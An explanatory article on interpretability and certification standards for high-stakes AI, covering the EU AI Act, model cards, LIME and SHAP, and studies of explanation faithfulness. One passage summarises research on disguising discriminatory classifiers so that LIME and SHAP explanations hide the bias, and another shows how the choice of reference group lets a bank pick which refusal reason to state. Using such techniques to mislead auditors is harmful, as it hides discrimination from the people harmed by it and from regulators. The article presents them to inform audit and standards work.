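# Certification and Documentation Standards for the Interpretability of High-Stakes AI Systems

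## What can be documented, explained and certified

Interpretability standards for artificial intelligence are voluntary or binding rules under which the makers of an AI system record how it works and help the people who rely on its outputs understand them. They matter most for high-stakes systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis, a job or bail. Researchers proposed one of the earliest such documents, the model card, in 2018. By late 2026 the European Union had given legal force to a first technical standard under its AI Act, the 2024 law that sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk.

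Compliance often ends in a certificate, and it is easy to assume that a certificate covers more than it does. It may show that a document exists and is complete, that a company follows a certain procedure, or that someone has measured a property of the system itself. A hospital or bank that buys a certified system will want to know which of these the certificate covers.

### A refused loan

A hypothetical bank scores loan applications with a formula. The score is 2 times income, in units the bank chooses, plus years of credit history, and the bank lends only above a cut-off. It refuses an applicant with income 3 and history 2, who scores 8. Real lenders use more inputs, but this formula is simple enough to check by hand, and the people involved with it need to understand different things about it.

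An applicant refused a bank loan needs to know why and what would change the decision. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on explainability published jointly by two international standards organisations, advises that explanations for loan applicants stress what they can understand and control. Here that probably means income, since nobody can build a credit history quickly.

The loan officer needs to know what a score means, how far to trust it and when to overrule it. The officer may also have to defend a refusal to the applicant in person. If the bank bought the model from a software firm, the firm is the provider under the AI Act and the bank is the deployer. Schnurr (2025) points out in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* that the Act's main transparency article addresses deployers. The article therefore serves the officer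 before the applicant.

An auditor cares less about this one refusal and needs evidence that the formula in the bank's files is the one running on its computers, and that the reasons in the refusal letters match it. The regulator needs evidence of whether the bank treats its applicants lawfully as a group, in a form that can be compared with evidence from other banks.

An explanation that suits one of these people can be inadequate for another. ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for an end user may put comprehension ahead of faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed. That trade-off may be reasonable for the applicant, up to a point, but it is a bad one for the auditor.

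### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Transparency is the availability of information about a system, its data, its maker and its limits, whether or not anyone understands how it works. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the system produces its outputs, or what a given output means. Explainability is the ability of a system, or a tool applied to it, to give reasons for its outputs.

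Others define these terms differently, and Schnurr found no clear consensus in the research literature or in work on standards. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards agency, uses transparency for what happened in a system, explainability for how it reached a decision, and interpretability for why it did so and what the result means to the user. ISO/IEC use explainability as an umbrella term for whatever enables a given audience to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour, and acknowledge that some circles call this interpretability. A supplier who promises "explainability" may therefore be promising an account of how the system reaches decisions under NIST's definition, but something broader under ISO/IEC's.

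For certificates, the most important distinction is between transparency and interpretability. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a large neural network and publishes the training data, the code, the test results and all of the network's parameters, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an application into a score. The bank could hardly be more transparent, but a loan officer who reads the whole file still cannot say why this applicant was refused.

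Schnurr makes the same point about large language models. The values of its billions of parameters specify such a model completely, but knowing them does little to help anyone understand the model or its outputs. Documentation can give the officer what Schnurr calls interpretability in the broader sense, an understanding of how this type of model works in general and where it tends to fail. The officer still lacks interpretability in the narrower sense, an understanding of why the system produced this output, whereas one line of documentation provides both for the original formula.

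### Three ways to make a model understandable

The simplest way is to build an inherently interpretable model, one that a person can read directly. ISO/IEC define simulatability as people's ability to apply a model's criteria in their heads and arrive at its output. The loan formula has this property, and so does a small decision tree, but a tree with ten thousand branches has too many rules to hold in mind, even though each rule is just as simple. The usual objection is that readable models predict less well. Schnurr argues that black-box models are often accurate because they capture complicated patterns, and that simplifying them typically loses some of that accuracy. Because this claim is about typical cases, a bank would have to test it on its own data before treating it as a reason to prefer the black box.

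A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model is built. It may be local, covering a single refusal, or global, covering the model's general behaviour. Some methods estimate how much each input contributed to a score, while others look for a change in the application that would have led to a different result. These methods work even on models that people cannot interpret directly, but the explanation can differ from how the model actually reached its decision. The ISO/IEC definitions allow for this difference. Under them, an explanation may express a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision without assuming anything about what caused it. For example, "income too low" could justify a refusal that a neural network based on the applicant's postcode. The specification also defines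 behavioural accuracy, the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system makes. An explanation could do well on that measure and still misdescribe the computation.

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers look for internal activity that tracks something recognisable, such as an applicant's income, and then alter that activity to see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters and internal activity as well as its inputs and outputs. Mechanistic explanations are not yet usable as evidence for certification. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) write in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that for many AI systems nobody can supply mechanistic explanations that engineers accept as proof of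 safety. In their view, the evidence has to come from tests, statistics and structured arguments that tie each claim to its support.

### Who checks, and what they do

ISO/IEC 17000, the standard vocabulary of the field, defines conformity assessment as showing that something fulfils stated requirements (ISO/IEC, 2020). How a requirement is stated strongly affects how easily it can be assessed. An assessor can readily check whether a refusal letter names the inputs that lowered the score. The vocabulary also allows general requirements, such as "The model shall be understandable", but the assessor must then rely on professional judgement.

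The vocabulary classifies assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the bank checks its own model. An assessment by a consultant is still first-party if the bank controls the consultant's work. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the model, as a lender thinking of buying it would. The vocabulary also includes regulators who implement consumer-protection law in this category. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no user interest in the model.

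An assessment can involve testing, auditing and attestation. Testing uses a set procedure to determine a characteristic of the object. For example, a laboratory might run past applications through the scoring model and count the errors. In an audit, someone gathers records and other information and judges how far the object meets its requirements. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer for NIST, stress that testing yields only evidence. Attestation is a further step, in which someone decides, based on the evidence, that the object meets the requirements and issues a statement saying so. The statement is called a declaration if the supplier issues it and a certification if an independent body does. Neither is in itself a legal guarantee.

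In the EU, accreditation is a national accreditation body's attestation that a certifier or laboratory meets the requirements for its own work. It covers the certifier's competence and gives a customer no information about the bank's model. The chain of independent checks ends with the accreditation bodies. According to Carnahan and Phelps, they attest to their own compliance with a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and peer assessment by similar bodies adds some confidence.

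Self-declaration can be a reasonable choice. Carnahan and Phelps describe it as usual where failure carries little risk, where suitable penalties exist, or where authorities can remove bad products from the market. High-stakes AI fits the first condition poorly. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), the AI Act nonetheless provides both a self-assessment route and one that involves a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state.

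A certificate can also become outdated, since the bank may retrain the model a month after an assessor examines it. Certification schemes deal with this through surveillance, repeating some of the checks at intervals to keep the certificate valid. Bisconti and Galisai note that full re-evaluation after every update can cost too much, so a standard for AI has to specify which changes require it.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

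A standard is a document that a recognised body approves by consensus, and companies are free to ignore it unless a public authority attaches legal consequences to it. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises private laboratories that check the safety of workplace products. Carnahan and Phelps explain that a laboratory must comply with ISO/IEC 17025 on testing and ISO/IEC 17065 on product certification to gain this recognition, but both standards are voluntary for other laboratories.

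The European method is more elaborate. The European Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for a standard that supports particular provisions of a law. A technical committee drafts it, consultants appointed by the Commission check how its clauses map to the law, and the national standards bodies vote. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The text is then a harmonised standard, and a provider who follows it is presumed to conform to the law.

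Bisconti and Galisai attribute the legal effect to the citation of a standard, not to the standard itself. They add that the provider must still comply with the law but no longer has to defend its own method line by line. The European Commission goes further in a reply that the European Ombudsman reproduces, treating manufacturers who rely on cited standards as automatically compliant. On either reading, the presumption of conformity extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, as the Commission states in its request for AI Act standards.

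EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete this process for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. During the three months in between, a provider that followed the whole standard did not gain a presumption of conformity with the Act by doing so.

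### What a certificate attests to

ISO/IEC 17000 allows almost anything to be the object of an assessment, including products, processes, data, claims, people and organisations. For the loan model, the choice is between a document, a procedure and a measured property.

To certify the document, an assessor compares the bank's file with a list of required contents: the model's purpose, the formula, the data behind it, its error rates and its limits. This is cheap, and two assessors should reach the same answer, but it does not establish whether the bank really uses the formula in the file. Some assessors check more than the file, and the name of a certificate does not reliably show how much they checked. For example, the AI Act provides for a "technical documentation assessment certificate", but the provisions that CEN-CENELEC quotes also let the notified body demand further tests or run its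 own.

A certificate for a procedure concerns the organisation. EN 18286 is a standard of this kind. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements for the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems. At the bank, a quality management system might require a trained officer to review each refusal letter before it is sent. Medical software provides a serious argument for certifying procedures. Under the EU's older medical device directives, notified bodies expected software makers to run a full quality assurance system, reasoning that nobody can test software exhaustively and that only sound development and follow-up can ensure its safety. The argument applies at least as well to neural networks. But a bank could follow its review procedure exactly and still send explanations that baffle applicants, if the procedure doesn't include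 asking applicants whether they understand them.

Certifying a property means measuring the system. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a method for testing it, but leaves the choice of material to the manufacturer. A comparable test for the loan model might measure how many scores officers can work out unaided from a batch of applications. Someone would have to decide how many is enough, and Bisconti and Galisai doubt that a general AI standard can set thresholds that make sense in every sector. Repeating the test is also a problem, because some AI systems give different outputs for the same input. Bisconti and Galisai would therefore check whether the measured property stays stable under controlled variation, rather than whether the outputs are identical.

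A test can be sound and still measure the wrong thing. Carnahan and Phelps observe that a standard covering only a coffee pot's cord cannot give confidence in the pot's electrical safety, because it leaves out the heating element. Similarly, a scoring model could pass a test of what loan officers understand without anyone having checked whether applicants can understand their refusal letters.

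## Model cards and datasheets, from 2018

In the late 2010s, a company that bought or downloaded a machine-learning model usually received little information about where it worked or failed. Problems tended to emerge only after the model was in use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recounts how Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru then tested three commercial programs that infer a person's gender from a photograph. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) reports that the programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but had error rates of up to 33% for darker-skinned women.

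Between March and October 2018, three groups of researchers proposed voluntary, standard documents that would give users this kind of information in advance. Gebru's group designed one for datasets, a group at IBM designed one for AI services, and Mitchell's group, mostly at Google, designed one for models.

### What the templates include

"Datasheets for Datasets" takes its idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a datasheet of operating characteristics and test results. Its questions follow the life of a dataset: why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it should and should not be used for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. The wording discourages yes-or-no answers. Gebru and her co-authors opposed automating the completion of datasheets because they wanted creators to think about their choices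 while they could still change them.

The group tested drafts with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. After outside lawyers commented, they also replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual questions. A datasheet can therefore supply material for a legal assessment, but someone else must draw the legal conclusion. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not meant as proof of what a dataset contains. At the bank, a datasheet would describe the past borrowers whose records shaped the loan formula, but it has no field for how the formula works.

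A model card is a document of one or two pages with nine sections. Its most distinctive feature is a breakdown of test results by group, such as age or sex, and by combinations of groups. In one example from Mitchell and colleagues, a program that detects smiles has a much higher rate of false "smiling" verdicts for older men than for any other group, which an overall error rate would hide. None of the nine sections is about interpretability. The paper mentions interpretability methods, and explanations suited to particular readers, only among optional details. The standard field closest to interpretability is the type of model, which at least distinguishes a points-based score from a neural network.

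*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) describes IBM's template for a whole AI service, which may combine several models. The template is based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, which manufacturers in many industries already use. It is the only one of the three with a heading for explainability. Under that heading, the supplier states whether the outputs are explainable, how it achieves this, who the explanations are for, and whether any people have validated them. The last item comes closest to covering a tested property, although the template sets no pass mark. In a different part, the supplier states which algorithm the service uses. "Proprietary" is a valid answer, but Arnold and colleagues say that a supplier who keeps the details secret should still be able to name the class of algorithm.

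### A model card for the loan formula

Suppose the bank writes a model card for its loan formula but keeps the weights private, as the template allows. With invented figures, the card might look like this:

| Section | The bank's entry | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Points score, version 1, by the bank's credit team. Inputs: income and years of credit history. Weights proprietary. | Interpretability, in part |
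| Intended use | Helps loan officers decide on personal loans. Not for mortgages or business loans. | Use |
| Factors | Age, because young applicants have short credit histories. | Performance |
| Metrics | Share of reliable borrowers (those who repaid) whom the formula would have refused. The bank lends above a score of 10. | Performance; interpretability, in part |
| Evaluation data | 2,000 of the bank's past loans, of which borrowers repaid 1,800. | Data |
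| Training data | Earlier loans from the same bank. | Data |
| Quantitative analyses | 12% of reliable borrowers refused overall: 24% of those under 30 and 9% of the rest. | Performance |
| Ethical considerations | A wrong refusal may push someone towards a costlier lender. | Use |
| Caveats and recommendations | No repayment data on people whom the bank refused. | Data |

The applicant who scored 8 can learn from this card that the bank used her income and credit history, that she needed a score above 10, and that the formula rejects many reliable young borrowers. She cannot learn her score, which input made it too low, or what would have changed the result. If the bank added the formula to the card, she could work out that, with two years of credit history, she needed an income above 4 instead of 3. She still could not check whether the bank had recorded her income correctly, because a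 model card describes the model, not individual decisions.

If the bank switched to a neural network with the same two inputs, it could update the card by changing little more than the model type and error rates, even though loan officers could no longer calculate a score by hand.

Mitchell's group hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to understand the model better and to seek remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. The loan card supports this concern. Its most useful line is probably the 24% figure, which gives a regulator a reason to investigate but does not tell the applicant why the bank refused her.

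### How much of the cards people fill in

Most of the evidence on voluntary model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. These figures show what people document when they aren't required to, but they may not apply to a company that sells software to banks, because many of the models on the site are experiments or hobby projects.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards by keyword for standard sections and found one on training in 74.3% of cards, on limitations in 17.4%, on evaluation in 15.4% and on environmental impact in 2.0%. About 85% of the environmental sections appear to have come from software that writes part of the card automatically. Among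 the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

Even makers that reported test results tended to give a single figure for the whole test set. Few gave the breakdown by group that was the main point of the original proposal.

More models have cards now. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted 2,305,649 models in December 2025, of which 753,881, or about a third, had no card. Many of the existing cards are probably templates that nobody filled in, since the most frequent words across all the cards included "information", "needed" and "optional", which appear in the site's blank template.

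Interpretability is one of the topics that model cards cover least. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, rated 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 topics and found nothing about interpretability in more than 80 of them. More than 90 covered the model's architecture and its evaluation metrics. The figure for evaluation is far above the 15.4% that Liang's group found, perhaps because Mamirov's group looked for the topic anywhere in a card rather than in a dedicated section, or because the models in their smaller sample were better documented.

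*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models, which found that only 14% had their training datasets disclosed and only 18% had any information about bias.

Automated checks of completeness can mislead. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, used an open-source tool to turn the public information on 97,940 models into machine-readable records. The explainability field was empty in every record, but so were the fields for intended use and performance metrics, which many cards do cover. The tool probably missed some of what was there, so the empty explainability fields are limited evidence that the cards omit explainability.

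The results for the description field matter more for certification. Nearly every record had text in that field, but only 0.22% had a meaningful description instead of a placeholder. An assessor who checked only that the field was filled in would have passed almost all of them.

### Whether better cards lead to more use

If good documentation attracted users, makers would have a reason to write it even if no law required it. Popular models tend to have longer cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,909 Hugging Face models and compared the top 10% by downloads with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. But the groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen model from the other group only about 65% of the time.

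Wu and colleagues say that their study cannot show cause and effect. A well-known company may attract downloads through its reputation and also employ people to write documentation. Makers may expand a card once a model becomes popular.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz looked for a similar link in April 2026. They ranked model cards by how many words each shared with NIST's draft documentation templates, then compared that ranking with the ranking by downloads. The correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, was 0.31 among 16 models sampled across the whole range of downloads, 0.33 among 92 models with between one and 100,000 downloads, and −0.04 among the most popular models.

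A correlation of 0.31 among 16 models could easily be due to chance. The larger sample is better evidence of a weak link, but shared vocabulary is a crude measure of quality. Longer cards tend to share more words with any template, and even a blank card would share some.

The best evidence comes from an experiment by Liang's group, who added cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. A Hugging Face employee wrote the cards, each about 600 words long, in about 40 minutes apiece. The researchers measured downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added, and compared the change with that of 92 similar models left unchanged. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison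 group.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This isn't very convincing, since it fell within the three weeks after both uploads and the comparison models were exposed to it too. Better cards may increase downloads, but an experiment with 42 models and two conflicting results isn't enough to tell. Downloads also don't measure whether users understood the models better.

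### The case for voluntary cards, and against

Arnold's group argued that FactSheets should be voluntary at first because nobody yet knew which questions belonged in them. Requiring outside checks while the requirements were still immature might hold back a young industry without making its products safer. The group expected buyers to favour suppliers who documented their services, and thought independent certification might follow where the stakes were highest.

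A card also takes little time to write, if 40 minutes is typical, but that covers only writing up information that already exists. Mamirov and colleagues point out that running safety tests and keeping track of data take more resources, and that disclosure can give away trade secrets. They argue that makers have little reason to take on these burdens while nobody can readily check the result.

The template's flexibility has made it harder for makers and buyers to share a common vocabulary, which is another purpose of a shared template. The 100 cards that Mamirov's group read had 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model. A bank comparing two suppliers would have to work out which sections correspond before it could compare their contents.

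The most serious objection is that makers describe their own products and nobody checks the descriptions. Mitchell's group conceded in the original paper that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's integrity, and that standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near term. They recommended using cards alongside other tools, such as third-party audits.

Even a thin card can give an auditor a claim to test. The bank states on its card that the formula would have refused 24% of reliable borrowers under 30. An auditor with access to the same 2,000 loans could recalculate that figure in an afternoon, and if it turned out to be 40%, the bank would have to explain a specific false statement. FactSheets make such checks easier because they include questions about how a third party could verify the results and whether any has done so. In IBM's example, a fictitious fingerprint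 service reports an error rate of 3.7% on a public dataset and offers outsiders access to test it, but no third party has.

This reply works much better for accuracy than for interpretability. Most cards contain no claims about interpretability, and a statement such as "easy for loan officers to understand" is too vague to check. To make it testable, the bank would have to report a measured result, such as the share of scores that officers work out correctly. Of the three templates, only the FactSheet would prompt the bank to do this, because it includes a question about human validation.

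## Experiments on whether explanations can be trusted

A bank that replaces its loan formula with a neural network can still give every refused applicant a reason by running a post hoc explanation method, which lists the inputs that seem to have mattered most to the decision. The best-known methods are LIME and a family based on Shapley values. They work on almost any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. Since 2018, researchers have tested whether such explanations match what the model does and whether they help the people who read them. Several of these experiments could be used as certification tests, although the explanations have often done badly on them.

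### How LIME produces an explanation

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", describes a complicated model near a single case by fitting a simple model to it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure. For a refused loan, it would work roughly like this:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the application, with random changes to the inputs.
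2. Run the network on each copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which shrinks as the copy becomes less like the real application.
4. Choose a small number of inputs and fit a linear formula to the scores, so that the copies with high weights count most.

The coefficients of the fitted formula are the explanation. A coefficient of 2 for income means that, near this applicant, an extra unit of income raises the score by about 2. If LIME were applied to the bank's original formula, it would return coefficients of roughly 2 for income and 1 for credit history for any applicant.

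Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may describe a network badly if the network's scores curve sharply even near the applicant. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing users the result. Because the copies are random, two runs can also give different reasons for the same refusal. Ribeiro's group consider the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook several sources of uncertainty in LIME.

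The original paper also shows how an explanation can reveal a flaw that an accuracy figure does not. A program that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared almost entirely in the atheism examples.

### How Shapley values produce an explanation

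Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to models under the name SHAP. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and divides among them the gap between an applicant's score and the average score of a reference group.

The calculation starts from the reference group's average score and fills in the applicant's own values one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in score when its turn comes. Since that change can depend on the order, the method averages over every possible order. For input *i*, the formula is:

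φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs already filled in, and |S| is its size. The sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the reference group. The fraction is the share of orderings of the n inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

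The applicant with income 3 and history 2 scored 8. If this year's average applicant has income 6 and history 4, the average applicant's score is 16. Replacing the average income with hers lowers the score from 16 to 10 if done before replacing history, and from 14 to 8 if done after. Income's contribution is therefore −6 in either order. The same steps give −2 for history, and the two contributions add up to −8, the difference between her score and the average applicant's.

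With a linear formula and independent inputs, there is a shortcut, which Lundberg and Lee give as a corollary. Each contribution is the input's weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the reference average. The shortcut makes it easy to see what happens when the bank compares her with someone else:

| Reference group (invented figures) | Average income | Average history | Income's contribution | History's contribution |
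|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's applicants | 6 | 4 | 2 × (3 − 6) = −6 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Applicants accepted in earlier years | 5 | 10 | 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 3 | 5 | 2 × (3 − 3) = 0 | 2 − 5 = −3 |

Income is the main reason for the refusal in the first row, and history is the main reason in the second. In the third row, income isn't a reason at all. The model, the applicant and the method are the same throughout, and every figure is correct. So if a standard requires the bank to state the main reason but doesn't fix the reference group, the bank can choose which reason to give.

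US lenders already have this choice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the rules for credit refusals, accepts reasons based on how far each factor's score fell below the average for all applicants. It also accepts reasons based on a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. These two methods correspond to the first and third rows of the table.

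A standard would also have to specify how to treat correlated inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes an observational variant of Shapley values, which accounts for correlations between inputs, from the interventional variant that SHAP software uses. If older applicants tend to have longer credit histories, the observational variant can attribute part of a refusal to age even though the formula doesn't use age. The shortcut for linear formulas works only for the interventional variant.

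### Explanations that miss what the model does

For image classifiers, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly drove the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested these maps by replacing the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. If a map explained why a network recognised a bird, it should change completely once the network can no longer recognise anything.

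Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the researchers scrambled the network. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of it was scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network. In maps from a third group of methods, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had scrambled much of the network, but the correlation between the old and new values, counting their signs, fell to about zero. An assessor who judged these maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

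The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats this check as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet, but passing it is weak evidence of quality. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites Yona and Greenfeld's finding that the outcome depends on the data used, so the check should not be the only basis for comparing methods. Researchers still use it on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new kind of vision model and found that the model's maps varied greatly once the weights were random.

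These failures were accidental, but a company might also want its explanations to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminated as strongly as possible, then disguised them. One judged German loan applicants purely by gender. Once it was disguised, LIME ranked a harmless input, the loan rate as a share of income, as the most important for 91% of the test applicants. SHAP ranked an input other than gender first for 85% of them. For a classifier that judged criminal defendants purely by race, the figures were 100% for LIME and 84% for SHAP.

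The disguise worked because both methods test a model largely on artificial cases. The version built to fool LIME still made the same decision as the openly biased classifier for every real person in the test data. An auditor who ignored the explanations and compared outcomes for men and women would have found the discrimination immediately. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack, but it can't guarantee that a supplier has no other way to disguise a biased model.

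Explanations can also make a model look worse than it is. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

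### Explanations that disagree

An auditor who compares several explanation methods may find that they disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same output. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

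The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top-ranked words. LIME and SHAP agreed well on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two other methods had a correlation of 0.001. In a separate online study, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to say which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

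Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. For the original loan formula, LIME always ranks income above history, because a unit of income counts for more. SHAP ranks history first if the reference group is the people accepted in earlier years. Both rankings are correct, since LIME measures the effect of a small change and SHAP measures how far the applicant is from other people. But an applicant whose refusal letter lists "income" or "credit history" can't tell which of these it means.

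*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree. This would give auditors more consistent documentation, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

More recent work shows that some disagreement is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and savings rise together among the bank's customers. One training run may produce a network that relies on income, and the next an equally accurate network that relies on savings. A ranking that stays the same for both networks must misdescribe at least one of them, so a faithful ranking has to change. The bank could avoid this by not ranking the two inputs against each other, but the ranking would then be incomplete. A standard that demanded all three would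 be impossible to meet, so the paper instead offers a template for disclosing how unstable a ranking is.

### What an explanation can predict

A refused applicant mostly wants to know what would change the decision. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at predicting this. The proof covers any method whose contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference average, and that treats inputs separately when the model does.

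Suppose a network uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 8, which is also the average score in the reference group. Income's contribution is then zero, but one more unit of income might raise her score steeply, lower it, or leave it unchanged. The contribution depends on the network's scores at incomes far from hers, so it is little guide to how a small change in her income would affect her score.

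This result concerns the worst case, and real networks might be easier to explain. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They then checked how well explanations predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only points near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

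Linear models are an exception, because all of these methods recover their behaviour exactly. They include the bank's original formula, which is simple enough to need little explanation. For other models, Bilodeau's group recommends changing the input many times and watching the output. In one of their examples, with ten inputs and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs of the model would detect more than 90% of the sensitivities that matter and raise no false alarms. This test gives a definite answer that an assessor could check, but the number of runs rises exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, so it is practical only for narrow questions.

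### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An accurate explanation is of little use if the reader can't act on it. In the largest trial on this point, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to use case notes and chest X-rays to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model and some with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

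| AI advice | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, heatmaps made a difference of 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, though even 7 points would not have made up for the harm.

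The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps contained evidence of this fault, since they highlighted bones, which show a patient's age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still accepted the diagnosis. These heatmaps might have passed a test of faithfulness alone, although they failed to serve the purpose regulators intended.

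Trials with more favourable results often leave out the hard cases. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations raised accuracy, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Such a trial can show that explanations persuade people to accept good advice, but not whether they would be just as persuasive if the advice were bad.

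Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly strengthened doubts about whether explanations can be trusted. A 2026 review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain. Another of the eight found that people without medical training understood and trusted explanations more when the explanations showed how a different image would have changed the result. That study measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, which are easier to improve than error detection.

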